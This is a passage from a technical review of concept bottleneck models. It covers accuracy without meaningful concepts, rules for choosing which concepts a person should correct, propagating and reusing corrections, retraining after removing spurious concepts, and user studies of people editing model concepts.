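where v is the largest variance of h(x) in any direction. Once there are at least as many random units as features, f can undo the mixing completely.

An invented knee model shows why. Suppose h(x) consists of a, which is 1 for a bone spur, and b, which is 1 for a narrowed joint space, and that severity is 3a + b. The unit named "spur" outputs a + b and the unit named "narrowing" outputs a − b. Then

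ŷ = 2 × (spur unit) + (narrowing unit) = 2(a + b) + (a − b) = 3a + b

Every grade is correct. But if a radiologist sets the "spur" unit to the true value a, the model computes 3a − b, which is two grades too low for every knee with narrowing.

Tapli and colleagues call a closely related weakness the linearity problem. In many recent CBMs, both the encoder and f are linear. With A as the encoder's weights and B as the label predictor's, the whole model is

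ŷ = B(A h(x)) = (BA) h(x)

which is just one linear classifier on the pretrained features. To test whether the concepts matter in such a model, Tapli and colleagues replaced them with random strings such as "yeoxs" and with words from the Wikipedia article on Roman law. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy stayed above 85%. They conclude that the model ignores its concept layer.

That conclusion is slightly too strong. The label predictor still computes its answer from the units, so overwriting a unit still changes the answer. A linear encoder can also learn a concept correctly. In the knee example, a model with units a and b and weights 3 and 1 reduces to the same classifier as the scrambled model. The two give identical answers until someone corrects a concept, so task accuracy can't distinguish them, but only one gives the right grade after the correction.

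To solve this, Tapli and colleagues put a non-linear step inside the encoder, according to their method section, although their abstract places it after the concepts. With this step, using random strings as concepts reduced accuracy from about 85% to about 60%, a clear drop but still far above the 1% that guessing would give.

The non-linear step also lowered accuracy with sensible concepts, from 88.0% to 82.3%. Tapli and colleagues raised it to 85%, matching the model in the random-string test, by also training f to imitate a linear classifier on the original features. They acknowledge that someone still needs to check whether this imitation brings hidden information back into the concepts.

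They also propose a test of the concept list before training. For each image, the test converts the 100 highest concept scores into probabilities and computes their entropy, which is low if a few concepts stand out. The test worked well with one vision-language model, SAIL, where the entropy was 3.66 for sensible ImageNet concepts and 4.50 for Roman-law words. It is unreliable with CLIP, where the two lists had almost equal entropy (4.479 and 4.480) and, on CUB, the Roman-law words had lower entropy than the bird attributes.

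### Using fewer concepts for each answer

If large numbers of concepts let f rebuild the original features, limiting the number it can use should help. Srivastava and colleagues count the concepts with non-zero weight for each class and average the counts. They recommend comparing models at an average of five concepts per class, which is also few enough for a person to inspect.

When models using CLIP's image features were limited to five concepts per class, trained concepts outperformed random ones. VLG-CBM reached 60.4% accuracy on CUB and 59.7% on ImageNet, compared with 25.4% and 18.0% for a random layer.

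The limit worked much less well when the underlying network had already learned to recognise bird species. A random layer on top of that network still reached 68.9% on CUB with five units per class, compared with 75.8% for VLG-CBM and 53.5% for a label-free CBM. Features that already separate the species can apparently pass that information through a few random units. A sparse f shortens an explanation but doesn't ensure that its concepts mean anything.

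Showing only the five largest weights of a dense model omits others that affect its predictions, so it can't replace training with a limit on the number of weights. When Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights, 49% of a label-free CBM's predictions on CUB changed, as did 81% of LaBo's. Only 0.12% of VLG-CBM's predictions changed, but it had been trained with an average of five concepts per class, so few weights were deleted.

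### Adding a few human labels

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, combine a pretrained model with a small number of human labels. They use only the model's embeddings, not its concept labels. They assume that images with the same concept tend to have similar embeddings even when the model's labels are unreliable.

For each concept, a Gaussian process predicts the value for a new image from the labelled images around it. The influence between two images with embeddings p and q depends on

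α² exp(−‖p − q‖² / 2ρ²)

where α sets the overall scale and ρ sets how quickly the influence fades with distance. The prediction includes an uncertainty, which grows where there are few labelled images nearby. A linear f learns the task from these predictions.

The experiments started with 40 fully labelled images, and each of five rounds added as many labels as 60 more images would need. The method used those extra labels for the concepts it was least certain about. For CUB, this totals about 38,000 labels, compared with about 540,000 for the whole training set. The table gives average F1 scores for the concepts. The fourth dataset contains images of skin lesions, and its concepts are seven types of lesion.

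| Dataset | Share labelled | Best machine-labelled CBM | CBM with equally few human labels | New method, CLIP / DINO | CBM with all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | 0.71% | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.91 / 0.89 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | 1.4% | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.69 / 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Skin lesions | 4.8% | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.67 / 0.66 | 0.65 |
| CUB | 7.0% | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.82 / 0.89 | 0.86 |

DINO here is an image network, not the similarly named object detector. The new method had better concepts than the machine-labelled models on all four datasets. Its probabilities were also far more reliable, with a calibration error of 0.02 to 0.04, compared with 0.14 to 0.89 for theirs.

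Part of the improvement comes from the embeddings. The ordinary CBMs used a smaller image network, which may be why even one trained on every label did worse on CUB than the new method with DINO. With DINO embeddings, a linear probe trained on equally few labels matched or beat the Gaussian process on CelebA and the skin lesions. The results still suggest that a few hundred labelled images can undo much of the damage from poor machine labels.

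### Do corrections work on these models?

In both studies, Debole and colleagues measured concepts and answers but not the effect of corrections. Better concepts should make corrections more useful, but evidence for that must come from other studies.

Machine-generated concept labels can be good enough for edits to help. The most direct test is the shuffling experiment by Shi and colleagues, whose labels came from an object detector. Editing the right units improved accuracy, and editing the wrong ones reduced it. However, some post-hoc models responded poorly to corrections, and on CIFAR-10, where Almudévar and colleagues used machine labels, corrections could make an ordinary CBM worse.

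Simulated corrections can also overstate how well corrections work for machine-labelled models. If the same pretrained model labels both the training and the test images, the corrections use each concept word in the same sense as the training labels, but a real person may use it differently. Training on machine labels and then correcting with human ones would be more informative, and is possible with CUB and CelebA because both have human labels.

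### What a stronger labeller would change

In their comparison, Debole and colleagues used labellers that were small or old by the standards of late 2026. They avoided larger vision-language models because of the computing required, and expected that such models might label better. The poor labels on Shapes3d are probably the result least likely to hold for newer models, since they concern basic colours and shapes. Better labels should also raise the concept scores of models that learn from them, as VLG-CBM's results on the birds suggest.

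The loss of accuracy has already shrunk as image networks have improved. In experiments by Tapli and colleagues, the best CBM reached 96.1% on the 100 ImageNet classes, compared with 96.6% for a linear classifier on the same features.

The random-concept theorem and the linearity problem would still apply with a stronger labeller, so high task accuracy would still be weak evidence that the concepts are meaningful. A stronger labeller also couldn't settle what people mean by CelebA attributes such as "attractive" and "big nose", on which careful annotators may disagree. Correct labels don't prevent leakage either. On CelebA, the CBM trained on human labels had a leakage score of 0.41, almost the same as LaBo's 0.42.

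## Which concepts to correct first, and how a correction reaches related ones

Pretrained models can label thousands of concepts, but a radiologist may have time to correct only two or three for each x-ray. How much her corrections improve the model's prediction depends on which concepts she picks and whether the model uses her corrections to revise the concepts she didn't check.

### Rules for choosing a concept

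Koh and colleagues corrected the bird concepts in random order and the knee concepts in the same order for every x-ray. A selection rule instead scores each concept separately for each image, and the person corrects the highest-scoring one first. Shin and colleagues compared several such rules.

The simplest one picks the concept the model is least sure about, whose predicted probability ĉ_i is closest to 0.5:

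s_i = 1 / |ĉ_i − 0.5|

This rule ignores the label predictor f, so it may pick a concept that hardly affects the answer. Another rule scores concepts by their influence on the answer:

s_i = Σ_j | ĉ_i × ∂f_j/∂ĉ_i |

Here f_j is the output for class j, and the derivative measures how much that output changes with a small change in the concept. Because the formula multiplies by ĉ_i, a bone spur that the encoder missed completely scores close to zero, even if it strongly affects the grade.

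Two more elaborate rules try out both answers the person might give. Let ŷ₀ and ŷ₁ be the model's predictions with concept i set to 0 and to 1. The first rule measures how far the prediction is likely to move, and the second how much its entropy is likely to fall:

expected change = (1 − ĉ_i) KL(ŷ₀ ‖ ŷ) + ĉ_i KL(ŷ₁ ‖ ŷ)

expected information gain = H(ŷ) − [ (1 − ĉ_i) H(ŷ₀) + ĉ_i H(ŷ₁) ]

Shin and colleagues print the second formula with the opposite sign, apparently by mistake.

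These rules can disagree. Suppose an invented knee model computes the probability of severe arthritis from two concepts, with σ as the sigmoid function:

P(severe) = σ(−2 + 0.4 × hardening + 4 × spur)

For one x-ray, the encoder gives hardening of the bone a probability of 0.5 and a spur a probability of 0.2, so P(severe) is 0.27.

| | Hardening | Spur |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability | 0.5 | 0.2 |
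| P(severe) if the person says no | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| P(severe) if the person says yes | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| Expected change (bits) | 0.006 | 0.31 |
| Expected information gain (bits) | 0.003 | 0.28 |

The lowest-confidence rule picks hardening, although neither answer would change the prediction much. The other rules pick the spur. The radiologist will probably confirm that there is no spur, but her answer has a one-in-five chance of reversing the diagnosis.

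Some questions also cost more than others. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, combine uncertainty, influence and cost in one score:

score_i = α × uncertainty_i + β × influence_i − γ × cost_i

They chose the weights α, β and γ using validation data. For chest x-rays, they consulted medical experts and set the cost of each concept at 1, 3 or 10, depending on how hard it is to label. In the example, a high enough cost for the spur would make hardening the better concept to ask about.

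Their influence term has a weakness. If p is the current probability of the predicted class, and p₀ and p₁ are its values after a no and a yes, then

influence_i = | (1 − ĉ_i) p₀ + ĉ_i p₁ − p |

Changes in opposite directions cancel out. In the example, an answer about the spur would shift the probability by 0.13 in one direction or 0.63 in the other, but the influence is only 0.02. If the probability were a linear function of the concepts, the influence would always be zero, even for the most important concept.

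### How many corrections the rules save

Using the lowest-confidence rule, Shin and colleagues halved the error on CUB after 12 corrections, compared with 43 in random order. When they corrected attributes in groups, it took 7 groups instead of 11. On skin-disease images, the expected-change rule did best, but its advantage over random order was smaller.

No rule for choosing which concepts to correct first was best in every setting. Expected information gain did worse than random order on CUB when training was sequential or joint. On artificial data, it was either worse than random order or the best usable rule, depending on how many classes had similar concepts. When Shin and colleagues corrected whole groups of concepts, the influence rule no longer did better than random order. Shen and colleagues found that ranking concepts by weight times predicted value did worse than random order,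 while ranking them by interactions between concepts helped.

The rules that try both answers need more computing, with 2k + 2 runs of f for k concepts, or 226 for the 112 bird attributes. That rarely matters, because f is usually small and an expert's time is expensive. Shin and colleagues found that sharing a fixed number of corrections across a batch of images, so that difficult images get more, usually worked better than giving every image the same number.

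Chauhan and colleagues tested their combined score on birds, chest x-rays and knee x-rays, and it clearly outperformed a fixed order on all three. They report the gain from five questions as 5–10% in their abstract but 20–25% in their results section. A simulated person who used the true answer to pick the most helpful concept each time did much better than the combined score. Better rules may therefore be possible, although no real rule can use the true answer.

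The savings on CUB are probably overestimated, because a model is often least sure about concepts that are hard to see. In one example from Chauhan and colleagues, the combined score selects the colour under the tail, which is in shadow, and the shape of the wings, which are closed. They present these as better questions than ones about visible features, but someone looking at the same photograph can't see these parts either. The simulated person looks up the answers in the species' labels. A practical rule would also have to estimate whether the person can answer.

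### Passing a correction on to related concepts

If a person tells an ordinary CBM that a wing is black, the unit for "red wing" keeps its old value. Correcting all the wing colours as a group fixes this, but it doesn't help with looser connections, such as mostly yellow birds being likely to have yellow crowns.

Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, add a small network v that revises the uncorrected concepts. It reads the partly corrected list c̃, and the label predictor then receives

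u_i = c̃_i if the person has corrected concept i, and v(c̃)_i otherwise

The person's answers therefore never change. To train v, Singhi and colleagues simulate sequences of corrections and penalise the difference between the revised list and the true concepts. The rest of the CBM can stay frozen, so this works on an already trained model.

On CUB, correcting every group of attributes brought a sequentially trained CBM to 93.9% accuracy. With realignment, it reached that level after about 16 groups instead of 24. On animal photographs, it reached 98% after 12 corrections instead of 19. Realignment sped up the improvement in concept predictions even more. Cutting the concept loss on the animal photographs to a tenth of its starting value took about 16 corrections with realignment and more than 60 without it. The gains were smaller on celebrity faces, where the model had only eight noisy concepts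 and stayed below 38% accuracy even with all of them corrected.

Realignment also improves the choice of which concept to correct next. Once the wing colour is set to black, the model's predictions for related concepts become more confident, so the lowest-confidence rule selects a different concept. When Singhi and colleagues applied the rule to the original predictions instead of the revised ones, much of the benefit disappeared. The network's usefulness also depends on the order of corrections used in training. When concepts were corrected in random order, a network trained on lowest-confidence corrections helped less than one trained on random corrections. This could matter when people choose for themselves which concepts to correct.

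Stochastic CBMs build the connections into the encoder. Vandenhirtz and colleagues have it predict a joint normal distribution over the concepts' logits, with a mean μ_i for each concept and a covariance Σ_ij for each pair. The covariance is positive if two logits tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. When a person corrects concept i and its logit moves from μ_i to η_i, the mean for concept j becomes

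μ_j + (Σ_ji / Σ_ii) × (η_i − μ_i)

Suppose the model gives "black wing" a logit of −1 (a probability of 27%) and "red wing" a logit of 1 (73%). Both have a variance of 1, and their covariance is −0.8. The person says the wing is black. Vandenhirtz and colleagues' method raises the black-wing logit as far as a 99% confidence region allows, which for a single concept is 2.58 standard deviations. The red-wing logit becomes 1 − 0.8 × 2.58 = −1.06, a probability of 26%. The confidence region guarantees that the shift goes in the right direction and limits its size, so that one correction doesn't completely override the encoder's predictions from the image. The corrected concept is passed to f as 1.

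The covariances can be the same for every image or depend on the image. The image-specific version did better on photographs, while the fixed version did slightly better on artificial data with fixed connections. In both versions, accuracy rose faster with the first few corrections than in a CBM that treats concepts separately. The autoregressive CBM, which predicts concepts one after another, also passes corrections on to related concepts, but it took 15 times as long to run on the test images.

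Hoffmann and colleagues added covariances to an already trained CBM. This took about 12 minutes, compared with more than two hours to train a stochastic CBM from scratch. On CUB, the area under the intervention curve rose from 0.955 for the plain CBM to 0.968, about the same as the full stochastic CBM. Turning the addition off restores the original model's predictions exactly, which could be useful for a medical model that regulators have already approved.

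*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a further improvement from modelling the joint distribution differently, in a way that makes expected information gain easy to calculate. Choosing concepts by expected information gain on CUB gave areas of 96.2% for a CBM with separate yes-or-no concepts, 97.7% for a stochastic CBM and 99.3% for the new model. The new model also had the largest area when concepts were chosen by lowest confidence or in random order.

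Passing corrections on to related concepts is unusually easy in CUB, because its concepts are labelled by species and a few true values can nearly determine the other concepts.

A model may also barely use the connections between its concepts. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) tested corrections to concepts that affect the answer only through other concepts. Task accuracy hardly changed until the simulated person corrected the concepts that feed directly into the answer. The paper attributes this partly to technical problems with passing corrections on and partly to the model predicting each concept mostly from the image rather than from related concepts.

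### When the usual connection doesn't hold

A connection learned from training data describes what is typical, and the case at hand may be an exception. Take the earlier knee model with the grade 0.2 + 1.5 × spur + 1.1 × narrow. Suppose that spurs and narrowing usually occurred together in the training x-rays, so their logits have a covariance of 0.8 and variances of 1. For a new x-ray, the encoder gives the spur a probability of 50% and narrowing 27%. The radiologist correctly marks the spur as present. By the same arithmetic as before, the probability of narrowing rises to 74%. (A stochastic CBM would average over many samples, but using only the mean keeps the example simple.)

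| What the knee has | True grade | No correction | Spur corrected alone | Correction passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spur and narrowing | 2.8 | 1.25 | 2.00 | 2.52 |
| Spur only | 1.7 | 1.25 | 2.00 | 2.52 |

If the knee has both findings, passing the correction on brings the grade much closer to the truth. If it has only a spur, passing the correction on raises the error to 0.82, from 0.45 before any correction. The encoder had correctly assigned narrowing a low probability, and confirming the spur raised it. For x-rays like this one, passing the correction on reduces the average squared error only if more than about half of the knees with a spur also have narrowing. That could be true at the hospital that supplied the training data and false at a clinic with younger patients. The confidence region doesn't prevent this error, because it uses the same learned distribution.

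Evidence from a trained model is less direct. In the robot-sorting task of Skirzyński and colleagues, allowing at most one perfect correction per robot raised a plain CBM's accuracy from 83.9% to 95.2%. The accuracy of an energy-based CBM, which also updates related concepts, fell from 86.9% to 83.4%. The two models differ in other ways too, so updating related concepts may not have caused the drop. As with other partial corrections, the model can become less accurate even when the correction is right.

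*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes passing corrections only from causes to their effects, because a stochastic CBM may also change concepts that are merely correlated with the corrected one. In its experiments, this method needed fewer corrections than other models to improve the remaining predictions. The simulated person corrected causes before effects, an order that suits this design.

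The restriction also discards useful information, because effects are often good evidence of their causes. If a person reports that a piece of metal is glowing, the model should raise its estimate of the temperature, even though the glow doesn't cause the heat. Causal connections may remain more reliable when the model moves to a new hospital, but a correction to one concept should still be able to change predictions about both its causes and its effects.

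### Reusing a correction on similar images

Even if a correction spreads to related concepts within one image, the model will make the same mistake on the next. Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, add a memory to the CBM. For each corrected image, it stores the encoder's internal representation and the concept values that the person entered. The system then finds the stored mistake most similar to each new image and applies the old correction if the distance between the two representations is below a threshold. Steinmann and colleagues set the threshold as high as they can without reducing accuracy on their tuning data.

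They compared this with fine-tuning, which continues training the model on the corrected examples. In the two digit tasks, the model classifies digits as odd or even. One task has very few training examples of the digit 9, and the other has misleading colours.

| Task accuracy | Original CBM | With memory | Fine-tuned CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted bird photographs | 64.8% | 69.1% | 74.7% |
| Digits with few 9s | 91.2% | 94.0% | 91.8% |
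| Digits with misleading colours | 68.6% | 74.9% | 88.1% |

On the bird photographs where the memory applied a stored correction, accuracy rose from 5.0% to 88.7%. The overall gain was smaller, which implies that the memory acted on only about one photograph in twenty. The bird test was also fairly easy. The stored corrections came from undistorted versions of the same photographs, so the system had to recognise a picture it had already seen rather than a new bird with a similar problem.

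Fine-tuning was more accurate on two of the three tasks, but a memory needs no further training, and people can inspect it and delete wrong corrections. Until someone deletes it, a wrong correction will affect every image that matches it. A correct one can also cause errors if a similar-looking image differs in the stored concept.

### Removing a concept and retraining

Some mistakes come from a concept that the model shouldn't use at all. A model that tells water birds from land birds may rely on a "beach" concept, because most water birds in its training photographs are near water. If it mislabels a land bird photographed on a beach, correcting "beach" wouldn't help, because the value is already right and the mistake comes from how f uses "beach" to predict the type of bird.

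In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) asked six people to look through a model's concepts and remove those that seemed irrelevant to the task. They tested PIP-Net, which uses 100 to 200 learned image patches as concepts, and a post-hoc CBM, which had about 10 to 30 named concepts. The table shows each model's accuracy on the group of images it handled worst, such as water birds on land.

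| Worst-group accuracy on the birds | PIP-Net | Post-hoc CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 25.8% |
| Concepts removed | 74.4% | 13.9% |
| Removed, then ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 33.2% |
| Removed, then the new method | 79.4% | 51.9% |

Removal alone made the post-hoc CBM worse. Enouen and Galhotra suspect that, with so few concepts, the model had relied on the background and made too little use of the bird's own features. Ordinary retraining brings back part of the problem, because the background still helps predict the label in the training photographs. In one case, users removed concepts such as "beach" and "lake", and the retrained model began to use "water" and "bamboo" instead.

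The new method, CBDebug, changes the training data. It first measures how strongly each removed concept appears in every training photograph. It then gives each photograph a weight:

weight = η / (1 − η)

Here η is a classifier's estimate of the probability that a combination of background and bird type comes from a shuffled copy of the data, in which the two are unrelated. Suppose half the birds are water birds, half the backgrounds are water, and 95% of the photographs match. Water birds on water make up 47.5% of the real data but 25% of the shuffled copy, so their weight is about 0.53. Water birds on land make up 2.5% of the real data and 25% of the shuffled copy, so their weight is 10. After weighting, the background no longer predicts the type of bird. CBDebug also mixes pictures of the removed concepts into the more typical photographs, for example by adding bamboo to a water bird on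 water.

The results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points for the post-hoc CBM on the birds. Weighting without the added pictures did slightly better in that test, at 55.6%. Improving the worst group can also reduce accuracy elsewhere. When a language model chose which concepts to remove from a model of celebrity faces, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3% but lowered average accuracy from 76.2% to 68.7%.

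Enouen and Galhotra tested only models that learn or generate their concepts without human labels for each image. Such a model may have a unit named "beach" that a person can find and delete. In a CBM with human-labelled bird attributes, the unit for "white wings" may instead contain hidden information about the beach, and deleting that unit would also remove a concept the model needs.

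## What happens when real people do the correcting

Most of the gains described so far come from simulated corrections. In the ImageNet test by Shi and colleagues, for example, simulated edits fixed 41% of the model's wrong predictions and changed fewer than 3% of its correct ones. A real person has to notice that a concept is wrong, enter the right value and decide whether to believe the new answer.

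### Emails and sparrows

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with 705 participants in total. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people judged whether photographs showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow. Each person classified ten items and never learned which answers were right.

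Both tasks used an independently trained CBM with six yes-or-no concepts, three pointing to each answer. The email concepts included "time pressure" and "operational tone", and the bird concepts included "striped chest" and "white throat". The model gave the right answer for eight of the ten items each person saw.

Bogani and colleagues randomly assigned participants to four levels of support. One group worked alone, and another saw only the model's answer. A third also saw which concepts the model had detected. The last group could click on a concept to switch it on or off and see whether the model's answer changed. Participants always made the final decision, so the table shows their accuracy rather than the model's.

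| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

On the emails, all three supported groups did significantly better than people working alone, but no better than one another. On the sparrows, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people working alone. People who could edit the concepts didn't do significantly better in either task than people who saw only the model's answer.

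People with editable concepts were also only slightly more accurate than the model, which was right 80% of the time. A simulated person who supplied the true concept values would have done much better. With those values, the label predictors correctly classified 93% of the test emails and all 59 test photographs of the two sparrows. The bird result was guaranteed to be high because CUB's species-level labels give every Savannah sparrow the same six values.

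The support mostly helped when the model was right. On sparrows the model got right, people with editable concepts scored 89%, compared with 74% for people working alone. On sparrows it got wrong, they scored 60%, while the averages imply roughly 70% for people working alone. This second difference wasn't statistically significant. On emails the model got wrong, seeing fixed concepts helped people avoid its mistakes, and they scored 68%, compared with 55% for people who saw only the model's answer.

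Part of the benefit of concepts may have come from the instructions. Everyone in the bird study saw three example photographs of each species, but only the groups with concepts received a list of the six features and the species each one suggested. They could have used that list to identify the birds even if they ignored the model's concept predictions.

### Did editing help, or did better participants edit?

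In the sparrow study, 30 of the 86 people who could edit concepts (35%) never did. Excluding them raises the group's accuracy from 83% to 86%, which is significantly higher than the 79% accuracy of people who saw only the model's answer (p = 0.049). Most of the improvement came on sparrows that the model had misclassified.

Leaving out the people who made no edits undoes the random assignment. People who choose to edit may be more motivated or attentive, and the comparison group still includes its less engaged members. The averages imply that the 30 non-editors scored about 77%. They had the same information as the group with fixed concepts, which scored 82%, so they may have been less careful than average.

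Bogani and colleagues reply that self-selection is unlikely to explain the whole result, because leaving out non-editors didn't produce a similar improvement on the emails. This is only partly reassuring, since effort may matter more when people are learning to recognise an unfamiliar bird than with the emails.

Comparing different photographs judged by the same people is more informative. Participants answered correctly for 88% of the sparrows for which they edited at least one concept and 79% of the others. Among people who edited at some point, the odds of a correct answer were still about 2.9 times as high on the photographs they edited. The analysis allowed for differences in people's general accuracy, so careful people doing more editing can't easily explain this. But participants chose which photographs to edit, and may have chosen ones with obvious mistakes. Allowing edits on a random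 subset of photographs would show whether editing itself improves accuracy.

The bird study also excluded 38% of its participants, mostly for failing attention checks, while the email study excluded 9%. Of the 196 people who failed a check, 130 were working alone. The people left in the group working alone were probably unusually attentive, which would make AI support look less useful than it was.

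### Which concepts people changed

Participants were more likely to edit a concept when the model had it wrong. They changed 22% of the wrong email concepts and 9% of the right ones. For the sparrows, the figures were 33% and 5%.

These rates don't guarantee a more accurate list of concepts. Each edit switches a concept to the opposite value, which repairs a wrong one and spoils a right one. If a share w of the concepts is wrong to begin with, the edits repair more than they spoil only when

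emails: 0.22w > 0.09(1 − w), so w > 29%

sparrows: 0.33w > 0.05(1 − w), so w > 13%

The precision and recall that Bogani and colleagues report imply that the email model got about 10% of the concepts wrong on its test emails. The bird model got about 39% wrong on its test photographs, judged by the species-level labels. At those error rates, participants would correct about two of every 100 email concepts and introduce errors in eight. Of every 100 sparrow concepts, they would correct about 13 and introduce errors in three.

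This calculation is rough. Bogani and colleagues selected the items they showed, so error rates may have differed in the study. Participants could also undo their edits, and the instructions encouraged them to explore. Language models had produced the email concept labels, so some edits that disagreed with them may have been correct. But the calculation fits the results. Participants were no more accurate on the emails they edited (82%) than on the others (83%), whereas editing was associated with higher accuracy on the sparrows.

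Unlike a simulated person, real people can make the concepts less accurate even when they mostly edit sensibly. This is because when a model's concepts are already accurate, people have many more chances to introduce an error than to fix one.

### Clear concepts or an unfamiliar task?

Bogani and colleagues conclude that CBMs are most likely to help when people are unsure of the answer, the concepts are easy to identify and people use the editing feature. The bird concepts, such as whether a bird has a striped chest, were clearer than the email concepts, such as whether an email has an "operational tone". When two of the researchers independently labelled the items, they agreed on 90% of the bird concepts but only 74% of the email concepts.

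Participants were also less familiar with the sparrows than with the emails. They gave their highest confidence rating to 25% of their email answers but only 12% of their sparrow answers, and someone who already feels sure has less reason to consult a model. The familiar task also had the vaguer concepts, so the two studies can't separate these explanations. The models' different concept error rates are a third possible cause. Testing clear concepts in a familiar task and vague ones in an unfamiliar task would help separate the first two.

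Even the clear bird concepts were defined slightly differently for the participants than in the model's training data. The encoder had learned CUB's labels for "brown crown" and "buff nape" (the back of the neck). Bogani and colleagues renamed these units "crested head" and "warm-coloured eyebrow" and gave participants definitions to match the new names. This mismatch would make corrections unreliable in many tasks, such as distinguishing 200 species, where a crest and a brown crown would indicate different birds. Here it may have done little harm, because the label predictor only had to distinguish two species, and each of its six concepts perfectly separated them in its training data, so any feature typical of Savannah sparrows could stand in for "brown crown".

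Editing may also make people more sceptical of a model. When asked whether the system could outperform a novice, people who edited concepts gave lower ratings than those who saw only the model's answer. The median ratings out of 7 were 4 versus 5 for the sparrows and 3.5 versus 4 for the emails. Overall trust didn't differ significantly.

### Dermatologists and Blackjack players

Two earlier studies directly tested whether people's edits improve a CBM's own answers. In one, *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), 12 people with dermatology expertise were asked to distinguish melanoma from seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless skin growth. Each person judged ten photographs, of which the model got 70% right. Seven people used sliders to edit concepts, but only 14 of their 93 edits changed the model's answer.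 These seven got 78.6% of the diagnoses right, compared with 78.0% for the others, though the study was too small to detect a modest benefit.

In the second study, 104 people played Blackjack with a CBM that recommended moves using concepts such as the total value of the player's cards. One version of the model was about 99% accurate on its test data and the other about 81%. People chose better moves when they saw the concepts than when they saw only the recommendation (p = 0.042 in a one-tailed test). Editing the concepts brought no significant further improvement.

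In the dermatology study and with the less accurate Blackjack model, people's edits generally made the concepts more accurate or left them as accurate as before. That Blackjack model's answers improved, but the other models' answers mostly didn't. Furby and colleagues suggest that the models gave weight to different concepts than people did. An incomplete concept list could also explain the dermatology result, since the simulated corrections by Shin and colleagues left many skin images misclassified too.

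Many of the edits weren't meant as corrections. Furby and colleagues classed 160 of the 243 Blackjack edits as adjustments, such as moving a slider to an intermediate value or changing the same concept repeatedly. In 60 cases, participants ended up close to the original value. A player might change a card to an ace to see what the model would recommend, rather than to describe the cards accurately. Bogani and colleagues also criticise using sliders for yes-or-no concepts, since it's unclear what a halfway value would mean.

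The experts agreed with the model's answer on 82% of the photographs where they didn't edit its concepts, although it was right about only 70% of the photographs overall. Furby and colleagues interpret this as too much trust in the model and argue that editing helped people judge it better. But the experts probably edited concepts when they already doubted the model's answer, so they would have agreed with it more often on the remaining photographs anyway.

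Furby and colleagues also describe an earlier document recommender whose recommendation accuracy improved by 20–47% when users edited its concepts. Users know their own interests well, so they may be better at correcting such a system than at correcting a diagnosis.

### How many concepts a person can check

People can't correct concepts they overlook. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, asked 125 Mechanical Turk workers to examine photographs of scenes. Some marked which concepts on a list were present, and longer lists made them slower and less thorough.

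| Concepts to check | Share of present concepts found | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds |

When asked to weigh simplicity against correctness, 82% of participants preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% chose 64. Bogani and colleagues limited their lists to six concepts partly because of this study.

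A simulated person can correct all 112 of the usual CUB attributes, but a real person would tire and miss many. Someone who replaced the model's whole list with her own observations could easily make the list less accurate. A CBM makes the task easier by filling in the list first, especially if a selection rule then picks a few concepts for her to check.

### When the person is unsure

People are sometimes unsure which label is right. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) asked 89 people to each label all 28 groups of attributes in two bird photographs, which produced 4,984 answers. A person who was unsure of the beak shape could give 70% to "dagger" and 30% to "pointed" instead of choosing one.

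Most people's stated confidence matched their accuracy reasonably well, but a few were far off. On average, people gave too little probability to unlikely options and too much to likely ones. Some of these apparent errors may have been correct answers, because Collins and colleagues judged the answers against averages for each species, so a person who accurately described an unusual bird would have looked mistaken.

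When Collins and colleagues entered these answers into trained models, some corrections fixed a wrong species prediction, but others changed a correct prediction to a wrong one. This happened even with an idealised rule meant to pick the most helpful concept each time.

In the earlier two-concept knee model, the grade is 0.2 + 1.5 × spur + 1.1 × narrow, with narrowing at 0.9. If a radiologist is 70% sure that there is a spur, she can enter 0.7:

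0.2 + 1.5 × 0.7 + 0.99 = 2.24

This is exactly the average of the grades with a spur (2.69) and without one (1.19), weighted by her confidence. A non-linear f trained only on zeros and ones may respond quite differently to 0.7. A safer method is to run f once for each possible answer and average the results:

0.7 × f(spur = 1) + 0.3 × f(spur = 0)

In experiments with artificially uncertain labels, Collins and colleagues found that training on such labels made models better at using uncertain corrections, but that too much uncertainty in training was harmful.

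How an interface asks about uncertainty also matters. When Collins and colleagues used the original CUB annotators' confidence ratings, accuracy sometimes depended heavily on the probability the researchers assigned to "probably". It also depended on whether they spread the doubt over every possible beak shape or only a few plausible ones.

### Models that learn when to ask

A person's mistakes do less damage if the model asks for her opinion only when she is more likely to be right than it is. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, train a CBM to make this choice. Each concept has an extra possible output, "ask the expert", and so does the final answer. The cost for each concept is

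- 0 if the model answers correctly, and 1 if it answers wrongly
- λ if it asks and the expert is right, and λ + 1 if it asks and the expert is wrong

Here λ is the price of asking, not the concept weight used in training ordinary CBMs. On average, it pays to ask when

expert's chance of error + λ < model's chance of error

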